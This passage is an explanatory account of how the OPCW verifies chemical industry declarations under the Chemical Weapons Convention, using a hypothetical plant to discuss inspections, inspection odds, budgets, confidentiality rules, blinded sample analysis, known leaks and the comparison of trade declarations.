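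Much of an inspection concerns what a plant could do. Inspectors ask what its reactors are made of, since glass-lined or corrosion-resistant vessels can handle harsher chemicals. They also ask about vapour detectors, air filters, fences and the medicines kept in the first-aid room. A plant secretly making a nerve agent would need protection for its workers that a paint-solvent plant would not. None of these features proves that a plant makes weapons, because makers of pesticides and medicines have good reasons to install many of them.

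#### Checking the records

The inspectors then compare the declaration with the company's own records, such as production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. For scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance, which tests whether everything that came in or was made can be traced to a use, a sale or a tank:

opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

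Suppose a site began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 60 tonnes and bought none. Its invoices show sales of 58 tonnes, its waste records show 2 tonnes, and it used none itself. It should have 5 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 3, the company must explain the missing 2 tonnes. The method works well against a clumsy theft, but less well if a customer has agreed to accept false invoices, because the figures will then balance. It also cannot reveal a loss smaller than the normal errors in measuring stock and waste.

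Because an OCPF has no named chemical to trace, inspectors check whether its total production falls within the declared range. They also check the declared product groups, number of plants, owner and address. At Calder, they would confirm that the site made less than 1,000 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025. They would not need a mass balance for its flame retardant because the quantity is below the Schedule 2 inspection threshold.

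| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length of the inspection | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Records inspectors check | Past three calendar years and the current year so far | Past calendar year and the current year so far | Past calendar year and the current year so far |
| What they try to establish about the declaration | Amounts made, processed and used are correct | Amount made is correct | Product groups, plant numbers and production range are correct |
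| What they try to rule out | Schedule 1 chemicals; diversion of the declared chemical | Schedule 1 chemicals; diversion of the declared chemical | Schedule 1 chemicals |

In each case the team has up to 24 more hours to write its findings, and the host can agree to a longer inspection. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit. Inspectors could ask to work around the clock, but in Britain they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

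#### Facility agreements

A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between the OPCW and a government for inspecting one site. For a Schedule 2 site, Part VII of the annex requires them to conclude one within 90 days of the initial inspection, unless both agree that it isn't needed. The agreement is based on a model text and sets out how often and how intensively inspectors will visit and what procedures they will follow, so the two sides don't have to renegotiate access each time. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have a facility agreement only if the host government asks for one, which makes sense because inspectors may not return to such a site for decades.

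#### Sampling

Occasionally the team also takes samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites, to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Two more inspectors usually join for this. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the team analyses them on site if it can, which requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space. Samples go to an OPCW-approved outside laboratory only if no other option exists. A government cannot refuse sampling altogether.

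Inspectors rarely use sampling, although it gives them evidence that does not depend on the company's paperwork. The OPCW recorded sampling in six of 200 inspections in 2024, in 11 inspections in each of 2015 and 2016, and in none in 2021 or 2022. Most inspections therefore depend on records, what the inspectors can see and what the staff tell them.

### The findings

Before leaving, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. Managers and National Authority officials can correct mistakes and ask the team to remove business secrets. The team leader and a government representative sign the agreed version. The team leader then discusses it with supervisors in The Hague, who may ask for changes. The final inspection report usually follows within two weeks, and the government and the company can comment on it before it goes to the Director-General.

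Problems fall into three grades, according to the UK government's guide.

| Grade | What it means | How Calder might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for further information | A minor difference between the declaration and the facts | It made 1,040 tonnes of solvent but declared the range under 1,000 tonnes |
| Issue requiring further attention | A serious omission or error that the government must correct | It also made 40 tonnes of an undeclared Schedule 3 chemical |
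| Uncertainty | Inspectors cannot confirm that the site is free of prohibited activity | It kept a building locked or could not produce its records |

An uncertainty suggests to other members that the country may be breaking the treaty, although lost paperwork can also cause one. In Britain the company would also risk prosecution.

Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They found issues requiring further attention at 11 inspections, and in 108 cases, more than half of the total, they recommended fuller information in declarations. Errors in declarations also led to three inspections of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) that did not qualify for inspection.

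These results are a better measure of the quality of the declarations than of the risk of weapons production. Many of the gaps behind the 54 per cent rate of incomplete declarations are a wrong address, a change of owner or a misread product code, and British officials tell companies that such differences are common at first inspections. The inspections that led to issues requiring further attention, about one in 18, are more worrying, because a cheat would also leave a plant or chemical undeclared. If the three unnecessary visits were among the 137 OCPF inspections, about 2 per cent of the sites inspected did not belong on the list, which would mean around 100 of the 4,441 listed OCPFs. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases, and the true number could easily be half or twice as large.

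Inspectors visited 200 facilities in 2025: 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The OPCW's Director-General reported these totals in March 2026 but did not include the inspectors' findings.

### The odds of a visit

In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, or 3.1 per cent. If every site had that same chance each year, a site would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − (1 − 0.031)^10) and would wait an average of 32 years between visits.

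| Category | Inspectable, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 87% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 24% |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 27% |

A site's real chance of inspection is higher if it is a Schedule 2 site that the Technical Secretariat considers risky or an OCPF that inspectors have never visited. It is lower in a country that has reached its limit of 20. In the hypothetical country with 1,000 sites, the average site would have at most an 18 per cent chance of inspection over ten years. Schedule 3 sites make chemicals with a history as weapons, such as phosgene, yet their chance of a visit was slightly lower than that of an ordinary solvent plant.

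### Would such odds deter anyone?

Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, which is lower than the chance of a visit because inspectors can miss violations. If inspectors detected the violation in only half their visits to a cheating OCPF, its chance of being caught within ten years would fall from 27 to about 14 per cent. The cheating might also last much less than ten years, and the chance of inspection in any given month is about a quarter of 1 per cent. The company would have at least five days' notice to stop work and clean up. Inspectors who came after the cheating stopped could still find gaps in the previous year's records, unusual equipment or chemical traces, but they seldom take samples.

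A larger scheme is more likely to be inspected. If it used five OCPFs, there would be a 79 per cent chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them within ten years. A government would also weigh the penalty, which is much greater than the fine a company might face for a false declaration. If caught using its industry for weapons, the government would have to answer to the convention's other 192 members.

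A government determined to make weapons could instead use a secret site, which routine inspections do not cover. Inspections of declared plants still make this harder, because the government cannot safely use its existing reactors, staff and suppliers. It must build or convert a plant in secret and keep its purchases out of the trade records, which costs money and means more people know. The UK government describes the checks as a way to build confidence that is also "intended to have a deterrent effect". The evidence fits the first aim better than the second. Regular visits show other governments that a country opens its industry to outsiders and keeps reasonable records, whether or not the visits would have caught a careful cheat.

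### How many inspections are enough?

The OPCW used to carry out 241 industrial inspections a year. The pandemic cut the number to about a third of that, and it has not fully recovered.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 241 | 241 | 241 | 241 | 241 | 82 | 80 | 160 | 196 | 200 |
| With sampling | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

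From 2020 to 2024 there were 487 fewer inspections than there would have been at the old rate. In November 2025 the members approved a budget for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW 2025), but they set the 2027 spending only provisionally, pending a review in 2026. The 2027 figure may have changed since, because the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision on the draft 2027 budget, dated 7 October 2026.

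The OPCW may also miss its 2026 target of 210 inspections. Inspectors had completed 45 by 10 March, which was about on schedule. But in a speech that day, the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the rest.

India has pressed for a return to 241 inspections. Its *Agenda Item 13* (2025), delivered to the members' annual conference, describes this as restoring the earlier level, not increasing it. The statement cites a decision the members took in 2023 and suggests paying for the inspections with money left over from 2024. At an Executive Council session earlier that autumn, India had argued that 241 inspections were affordable in 2026 too, within a budget that did not grow in cash terms. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* calls industry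 verification a "cornerstone" of the treaty and welcomes the planned return to 241. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Chris Rampling, supported the return again in March 2026 in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

The case against more inspections is that they are expensive and find little. The OPCW budgeted €22.3 million for its inspections programme in 2024 (OPCW, 2024), or about €97,000 for each of that year's 229 inspections, including those of old weapons. But the programme also paid for special missions, so an extra visit to a factory costs much less. Between 2026 and 2027, the verification budget rises by about €963,000 and the number of industrial inspections rises by 31. If the whole increase paid for those inspections, each would cost roughly €31,000, though this is only a guide because prices and other work also change from year to year. The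 OPCW also saves on travel by combining visits, and in 2024 its inspectors made 54 trips that covered more than one inspection.

Inspections also take up company time, because managers have to prepare records and escort the team for a day or more. A year with 200 inspections and no uncertainties could mean that inspections deterred cheating, that nobody wanted to cheat, or that cheats hid their work well. The clean record is therefore not enough to decide whether the OPCW should do more inspections or fewer.

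The extra inspections would raise an average OCPF's chance of a visit only modestly. If the OPCW had done 241 inspections in 2024 and used all 41 extra ones on OCPFs, that chance would have risen from 3.1 to 4 per cent a year, and from 27 to about 34 per cent over ten years. A 50 per cent chance over ten years would require inspecting almost 300 OCPFs a year, more than the OPCW's old total for all categories.

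Sending the same 41 inspections to Schedule 2 sites would raise the chance of a visit there from about 18 to 36 per cent a year. Schedule 2 inspections in 2024 took 18 inspector days each on average, against about 8 for an OCPF, so the extra visits would need some 740 inspector days instead of 340. They would also fall on the 24 countries with inspectable Schedule 2 sites, while 80 countries have inspectable OCPFs. During 2024, members discussed how the Technical Secretariat assesses risk at Schedule 2 sites and how well it selects OCPFs. For a government worried about diversion, those methods matter at least as much as the choice between 200 and 241 inspections, because they determine whether inspectors see the plants that could most easily be used to make a weapon.

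## How trade secrets are protected

In a day at Calder Organics, OPCW inspectors could learn who buys its solvent, how hot its reactors run and which additive keeps the product stable. These facts would be useful to a competitor but of little use to a weapons maker. They are confidential business information, meaning information whose release would harm the company. Tanzman and Kellman also include price codes, cost reports and production methods, and note that a small process refinement can give a chemical firm a significant edge. The law usually protects such information only while its owner keeps it secret, so a company cannot regain that protection after a leak.

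The treaty's own protections are in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. Member states adopted a more detailed Policy on Confidentiality in May 1997. The revised policy (OPCW, 2017) is more than 60 pages long.

### What the OPCW may ask for

A trade secret is safest if the company never has to disclose it. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs and must specify that information as precisely as possible. The declaration forms therefore leave out Calder's recipes and give its solvent output only as a range.

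Inspectors work under the same limit. They may request only the information they need for their mandate, and they may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance or include it in their reports. If an inspector looking for scheduled chemicals notices an unusual additive in Calder's solvent building, he may not write it down, but he may still remember it.

Under the OPCW's policy, relevance is judged case by case. If a host government objects to a fact in the preliminary findings, the inspectors must consult it fully, but the government cannot have the fact removed if they still consider it relevant. A government also may not use a confidentiality label to conceal a violation. Without these exceptions, a government that violated the convention could classify the evidence against it.

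### Three levels of secrecy

The OPCW protects the information it receives according to how much damage a leak could do to a state, a company or the treaty.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm | General reports on inspections; routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports; facility agreements; unpublished facts about production processes |
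| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results; process diagrams; customer lists with the quantities sold |

A government that supplies information, including annual declarations, chooses which of the three confidentiality levels applies to it. If a government sends something that looks confidential without marking it, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and asks the government to confirm it. OPCW staff propose levels for the documents they write, and the Director-General makes the final decision. Inspectors must treat sensitive information they learn on site as Highly Protected if nobody has given it a level.

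Calder can ask its National Authority to mark its flame-retardant figures as Highly Protected, but it has no formal role in the decision because the OPCW takes its instructions from the government. Once the government has chosen a level, the OPCW cannot lower it without the government's written consent, and the protection has no end date unless the government sets one. The OPCW may publish general facts about how the treaty is working, but it needs a government's consent to publish information that government supplied, even if the information is unclassified.

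Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW. Its reports name Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States, but call the eighth "a State Party" because that government asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. Arms control researchers have long identified the country as South Korea, but the OPCW still cannot print the name. A government that can keep its own former arsenal officially secret for decades can do the same for a company's production figures.

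Classification determines how carefully people must handle a document, but other member governments can still receive the declarations that the treaty entitles them to see.

### Who may see a file

OPCW staff of any rank need a reason connected with their duties to see a confidential file, and for Highly Protected information they also need written authorisation for each case. The OPCW must record who opened a file and when. Staff can copy a Highly Protected document only with the consent of another senior official or under a standing order, and each copy has a number. As far as effective verification allows, staff store site information under codes, so that a stray page about Calder's reactors would not carry Calder's name.

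Governments have some control over who handles their data. The OPCW must tell a government at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that country. For inspectors, notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement, and a government may refuse a particular inspector.

In a guide for governments, the OPCW (2008) asked them not to send classified material by e-mail, post, courier or fax. Instead, an accredited diplomat made an appointment and brought the papers to a particular room at the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, where two staff members checked the diplomat's identity card and signed for the delivery. The OPCW now also has an electronic channel, the Secure Information Exchange system.

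Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The Confidentiality Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. But a signed contract is easier to enforce than a general treaty duty, and a chemical recipe can stay valuable for much longer than five years. This problem comes up regularly because the OPCW limits most of its staff to about seven years of service, and former inspectors are usually still of working age and have expertise that chemical companies can use.

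### What a host may cover up

The Confidentiality Annex lets a host government point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The managed-access rules for shielding such things are most detailed in Part X of the Verification Annex, which deals with challenge inspections. Under Part X, a host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, equipment and stores
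- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present
- ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, let only certain inspectors into a particular area

Suppose Calder has built a new distillation column whose operating temperatures are a trade secret. The managers could turn off the control-room screen that shows them and let the inspectors examine the column and its pipework. The inspectors could see, without knowing the temperatures, that the column is connected to the solvent tanks and lacks the protective equipment that a nerve-agent plant would need.

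The right to withhold things from inspectors could also help someone hide a weapons line, so a host that uses it during a challenge inspection must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld has no forbidden use. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At a routine inspection, a host that hides too much risks a finding of "uncertainty", the most serious of the three grades. Managed access therefore gives a company some choice about how to answer inspectors' questions, but the company cannot simply refuse.

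### What may leave the site

The Confidentiality Annex requires inspectors to remove as little confidential information as possible. Photographs, site plans and process diagrams can stay locked up at the plant until inspectors return. Inspectors give the government copies of the material they take away. The government can stop material from leaving the site if it considers the material confidential and has not received a copy.

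The OPCW's policy treats objects as information too. Dust on a boot or residue in a filter might tell a chemist something about a process, so the policy suggests several precautions:

- inspectors can change clothes or leave personal belongings outside an area
- they can clean their equipment before they leave
- they can send equipment to The Hague under joint seal and clean it there, with the host watching if it wishes
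- they can leave removable parts that hold unrelated secrets at the plant, or as a last resort the whole instrument

These protections may not delay the inspection. If inspectors accidentally collect anything sensitive and irrelevant, they must return it to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision.

Samples cause more concern than documents because a laboratory can learn much more from them than the inspectors asked for. Any competent chemist could identify the additives in Calder's solvent from a few millilitres. An outside laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement with the OPCW before it receives a sample. The OPCW tracks each sample and tells the government when the laboratory has destroyed or returned what was left.

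### How blinded analysis works

It is safer to analyse the sample at the plant with software that hides most of the results. The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, with a mass spectrometer, which identifies each component from the fragments it breaks into. In blinded mode, the software compares the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows inspectors only the matches.

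| Step | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant staff take a sample | Where it came from and what it looks like | Its composition |
| 2. The team prepares it, for example by dissolving it in a solvent | A small vial of liquid | Its composition |
| 3. The chromatograph heats it and separates the components, which emerge at different times | The instrument running | The chart with a peak for each component, which would show how many there are and roughly how much of each |
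| 4. The spectrometer breaks up each component and records the masses of the fragments | The instrument running | The pattern of fragments, which works like a fingerprint |
| 5. The software compares the patterns and timings with its library | Nothing yet | All the comparisons that fail |
| 6. The software reports the result | The name of any listed chemical and how closely it matched, or a report of no match | Everything else in the sample |

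Suppose a sample from Calder's solvent building contains butyl acetate, leftover butanol, the secret additive and a trace of DMMP, the flame retardant that Calder makes in another building. The inspector's screen would show only the DMMP, so the additive would stay secret. The inspector would ask how a Schedule 2 chemical got into the solvent building, and Calder could explain that the two buildings share a pump. The explanation would be easy to check because Calder has declared its DMMP.

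Blinding makes mistakes harder to correct. Some harmless chemicals break into fragments much like those of a listed chemical, so the software may report a false match. An inspector who could see the full results might spot the error in minutes. In blinded mode, the team may have to ask the host to reveal the data for that component, and the host must either disclose a little more or leave the suspicion unresolved.

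Blinded analysis also cannot find a chemical that is missing from the library, so it is a good test only for known weapons chemicals. The treaty, however, bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. For example, members added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

The host also has to trust the instrument. The software can hide the chart in the third step from the inspector, but the instrument still has to measure those components to reject them. A suspicious company would want to know what the computer stored. The rule on leaving removable parts at the plant could allow Calder to keep a disk that held the full results. Few companies have had to think about this, because inspectors rarely take samples.

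### Secrecy in domestic law

A copy of Calder's return also stays with its own government, where journalists or competitors might request it under a freedom-of-information law. Tanzman and Kellman warned in 2000 that valuable information could be lost this way unless the law exempted it. They also noted that the main treaties on patents and copyright did not protect confidential business information. The United States and Britain wrote protections into their laws implementing the CWC.

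In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 exempts confidential business information that the government obtains under the treaty. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act makes it a crime to disclose protected information without consent, with listed exceptions. This prohibition also blocks public requests, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that another law forbids officials to release.

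| Who may still receive the information | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW and other member states | Yes, as the treaty requires | Yes, for the purposes of the treaty |
| Police, prosecutors and courts | Yes, to enforce this or any other law | Yes, for any criminal investigation or proceedings |
| The legislature | Committees of Congress with a relevant role, on written request | Not a listed exception |
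| The public | If the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest | In an emergency involving danger to the public |
| Longest prison sentence for wrongful disclosure | Five years | Two years |

Britain also allows disclosure to enforce import and export controls, and to the International Court of Justice in a dispute about the treaty.

The American exception for the national interest is the broadest of these, because it does not require an emergency. The government must normally warn the company first, and the company can object. Under the police exceptions, a declaration that a company filed to show that it makes no weapons could become evidence in an unrelated criminal case. German law is stricter on this point, according to Tanzman and Kellman, and lets authorities use the data only for the purpose for which they received it. South Africa punishes wrongful disclosure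 with up to ten years in prison.

When the OPCW passes confidential information to a member government, that government should protect it at least as well as its own comparable secrets. If the Director-General asks, the government must explain how it handles the information. The level of protection therefore depends on the receiving country's own rules, and some countries guard commercial secrets far more carefully than others.

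### If a secret gets out

If a former inspector sells Calder's process to a competitor, Calder cannot complain to the OPCW directly and has to persuade its own government to do so. The Director-General must investigate promptly if a member state alleges a breach or there are other reasonable grounds to suspect one. An unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach even if it was accidental and did no harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation.

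The investigation begins with a preliminary review of whether there is a case to answer. If there is, the Director-General can interview staff, ask governments how they handled the information and suspend an employee under suspicion. Calder's government can nominate company representatives for the investigators to consult. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send an interim report to those directly involved. The final report has a full confidential version and an edited one that other member states can request.

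Serving staff face penalties under the OPCW's disciplinary rules. The Director-General can censure former staff, bar them from working for the OPCW again or take away benefits such as those from its provident fund. These sanctions would matter little to someone a competitor has already paid.

Criminal prosecution is harder. OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official acts, and they may keep it after they leave. The Director-General can waive it only for a serious breach, and only after establishing that the individual was responsible and that the breach caused damage. The staff member can appeal the waiver. Prosecutors must then have jurisdiction over the offence, which OPCW policy leaves governments to settle case by case. If a former inspector has moved to a country outside the treaty, the OPCW can only encourage that country to act.

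If the dispute is between a government and the OPCW, it goes to the Confidentiality Commission. Member states appoint its 20 commissioners for two-year terms, four from each of the treaty's five regions. The commissioners serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. Two governments can agree beforehand to accept its decision as binding. Companies cannot bring cases.

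Calder would have little chance of recovering its losses from the OPCW. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to the member states. Calder could sue the former inspector or the competitor in a national court, if it could prove what happened and overcome the immunity.

American companies have a better remedy because the 1998 Act lets them claim against the US government when an OPCW inspector's actions cause them to lose proprietary information. A company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries diplomacy and other remedies. If the company then presents a plausible initial case in court, the government has to disprove it. In member states without such a law, the company bears the risk of a leak. The US law moves that risk to taxpayers, which is reasonable because their government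 agreed to admit the inspectors.

### The record so far

The best-known confidentiality breaches involved investigations into the use of chemical weapons, not company secrets. This is only mildly reassuring for industry, because the OPCW keeps the full reports of its breach investigations confidential, and a company might never learn that a leak had helped a rival improve its process.

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, outside the OPCW's headquarters. The officers had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing login details. The Dutch seized the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow, but did not disclose the operation until 4 October. Russia denied any wrongdoing. The likely target was the OPCW's investigations, since it was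 then dealing with both the Salisbury attack and the alleged chemical attack in Douma, but access to its network could have put other files at risk too. The Dutch said the officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez does analysis for the OPCW.

The next day, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly claimed that confidential results from the Spiez laboratory showed BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the Salisbury samples. The laboratory could not correct him because its contract with the OPCW bound it to secrecy, so he benefited from the confidentiality he had breached, at least for a few days. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had added a precursor of BZ to a control sample to test the analysts. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* describes the disclosure as unprecedented and the Director-General's response to the Executive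 Council on 18 April as an unusually sharp rebuke. The Director-General can discipline his own staff, but when a government is responsible he can do little more than investigate and refer the matter to the Executive Council.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes a leak from inside the Douma investigation. An internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders appeared in May 2019 on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, and the Director-General opened an investigation in July. According to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*, the investigators concluded that two former inspectors had committed "deliberate and premeditated" breaches of confidentiality. They recommended more training and a review of the OPCW's internal rules.

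Supporters of the two men regard them as whistleblowers who objected that the official report on Douma had left out contrary evidence. The OPCW replied that one of them had left before the team did most of its work, so he did not know all the evidence. Whoever was right about Douma, the strict secrecy rules that protect a company's recipes also make it hard for outsiders to judge a dispute among inspectors.

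In December 2021, intruders forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters and injured a security guard. They reached the secure area, but confidential information from member states remained protected, according to OPCW (2023). The organisation set aside €810,000 to start strengthening the building. By the end of 2024 it had rebuilt the entrance lobby, and it estimated that meeting the United Nations' minimum security standards would cost another €6 million.

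Carelessness is much more common than spying or break-ins. The OPCW counted 25 incidents in 2023 in which member governments mishandled confidential information, and 10 in 2024, after it had trained officials from the National Authorities. These errors did not necessarily leak information. The OPCW also recorded a large number of cyberattacks in 2024, many of them sophisticated and aimed at particular staff members. To limit the damage from a stolen password, it introduced a tool that monitors the accounts with the widest access to its systems.

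## What other governments learn, and what they cannot

The secrecy rules keep Calder Organics' figures from its competitors, but its declaration is meant for other governments. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW must "routinely" give members the data they need to be assured of one another's compliance. These data include the initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty requires every member to receive.

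### What reaches a foreign government

The right to see other members' declarations is limited. The Confidentiality Annex provides for members to receive them "in accordance with" the Verification Annex, which, for Schedule 2 sites, lets members request only a list of declared sites, without amounts, capacity or purpose. One government could therefore cite the Confidentiality Annex to ask how much flame retardant Calder made, while another could cite the Verification Annex to withhold the figure.

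Inspection reports are also restricted. The report on Calder goes to its government and the Technical Secretariat. If it contains secrets, Secretariat staff must put the information into a less sensitive form before anyone else receives it.

| Information about a Schedule 2 site | Technical Secretariat | Other member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, address and chemical | Yes | On request | No |
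| Amount, capacity and purpose | Yes | Not on the list of sites | No |
| Result of an inspection | Full report | General reports, or an edited version | Yearly totals |
| Date the government filed its declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The yearly totals do not name countries. In its report on 2024, the OPCW counted 11 inspections that led to issues requiring further attention, but a government worried about a neighbour cannot tell from that report whether any of the 11 took place in that country.

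The OPCW publishes the name of every government that has filed a declaration, with its date and category. Anyone can see that 24 governments, including those of China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States, filed plans for their Schedule 1 facilities in 2026.

Members learn more when a dispute becomes political. The Technical Secretariat circulates letters between governments through Catalyst, an online system for members. In early 2026 these included a statement by five European governments accusing Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia's replies. A 2013 Executive Council decision on Syria obliges the Technical Secretariat to share relevant information with every member, but no such decision covers an ordinary solvent plant.

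### What a clean inspection tells an outsider

If inspectors visit Calder's solvent building and find nothing wrong, a foreign government can reasonably conclude that the plant exists, that its output fits the declared range, and that a small international team saw no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals there during a visit of about a day. It cannot conclude that Calder's customers are honest, or that the plant will still be compliant next year.

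How much a clean inspection reassures other governments depends on how often inspectors would catch a cheat. If two of 200 plants like Calder were secretly diverting chemicals, and inspectors caught cheats half the time, visiting all 200 would expose one on average. One of the 199 plants with clean results would still be cheating, so the chance that any one of them was a cheat would have fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

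A plant that has never been inspected has no bad findings, but the chance that it is cheating is still 1 per cent. Most unscheduled chemical sites will go ten years without an inspection, and other governments could easily mistake the lack of findings for evidence of compliance.

### How complete the declarations are

For 2023, 102 governments declared their activities, 76 of them on time. For 2024, 76 again filed on time, and the total had reached 101 by March 2026. About a quarter of the governments that filed for each of those years were therefore late. For 2025, 72 governments filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026, six of them with "nil" declarations, which state that there was nothing to report.

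Belgium declared its 2024 activities on 1 April 2025, one day after the deadline. Indonesia took until August, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a full year late. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore warned the Technical Secretariat that they would have trouble meeting the 2026 deadline. Iran, which has Schedule 2 and 3 sites and had filed on 5 March the previous year, was missing from the on-time list for 2025. The OPCW gave no reason in its note.

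The gap in declarations is smaller than a count of governments suggests, because the countries that produce the most chemicals file. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States all met the 2026 deadline. In the declaration round for 2023, governments updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of declarable "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs).

The 92 members that filed nothing for 2024 are harder to judge. Most of them probably have little or no chemical industry, but they did not say so, whereas 11 other governments filed nil declarations. At the end of 2024, 29 of the 193 members had not reported any law to carry out the treaty, and another 36 had laws that covered only some of the basic measures. A government without the power to demand figures from companies may not know whether it has anything to declare.

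### Two governments and one shipment

The OPCW can check a government's trade figures without an inspection. The exporting and importing governments both declare the same chemical, so the Technical Secretariat can compare their declarations. A mismatch is called a transfer discrepancy. For example, Calder's 2 tonnes of DMMP should appear in both its own government's declaration and Japan's.

Several ordinary events could make the two figures differ, and so could a crime. The cases below are invented.

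| What happened to the 2 tonnes | Exporting government declares for 2025 | Importing government declares for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The ship left in December and arrived in January | 2 tonnes | Nothing (2 tonnes the next year) |
| A trader in a third country received the drums and sent them on | 2 tonnes to the final buyer's country | 2 tonnes from the trader's country |
| The DMMP was in a 65 per cent solution, and the importer reported the weight of the whole liquid | 2 tonnes | 3.1 tonnes |
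| The buyer did not know that it had to report | 2 tonnes | Nothing |
| The buyer diverted the drums to a weapons programme, and its government hid this | 2 tonnes | Nothing |

The last two cases produce identical declarations. Someone has to contact the importing government, and perhaps the buyer, to tell them apart.

Comparing declarations is a weak way to detect diversion because mismatches are so common. Governments' declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. Of those, 567 (70 per cent) did not match, and the mismatches involved 89 governments. A real diversion could be among them and look the same as a mismatch caused by a late shipment. The Technical Secretariat follows up with the governments, and officials discussed the problem at regional meetings in 2024, but the OPCW's report does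 not break down the 567 by cause or give the number resolved.

Differences in national rules probably explain many of the mismatches between trading partners' figures. Britain collects trade figures from firms of any size, while the United States sets a minimum. Some importing countries do not file at all. In the 2023 figures, 124 members traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 filed declarations that round. At least 22 trading countries therefore appeared only in their partners' figures, though some may have traded too little to have to file.

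The figures agree much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, where the sending and receiving governments each notify the OPCW of every transfer. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both governments reported 28, and only the receiving government reported the other. But officials can check each of 29 shipments a year, while trade in Schedule 3 chemicals came to about 569,000 tonnes.

Despite false alarms, comparing import and export declarations makes lying harder, because a government that understates its imports needs the exporting government to understate its exports by the same amount. The comparison doesn't work for exports to countries outside the treaty, which have no duty to declare what they received. In the 2023 declarations, seven members reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries. The trade figures also leave out unscheduled chemicals.

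### The inspection that nobody requests

The negotiators created challenge inspections to look for secret factories, which routine inspections don't cover. The host cannot legally refuse one, although it can use managed access to protect confidential information. No member is publicly known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

The usual explanations are political. A government that requests an inspection has to explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The request is also a public accusation, and the accused government may respond with one of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to have been cleared.

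The treaty's rules add to the risk. The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members, 31 of the 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It can also consider charging part of the cost to a government that it finds has abused the procedure. The host must get at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime, but its staff could still destroy a small amount of nerve agent in those five days.

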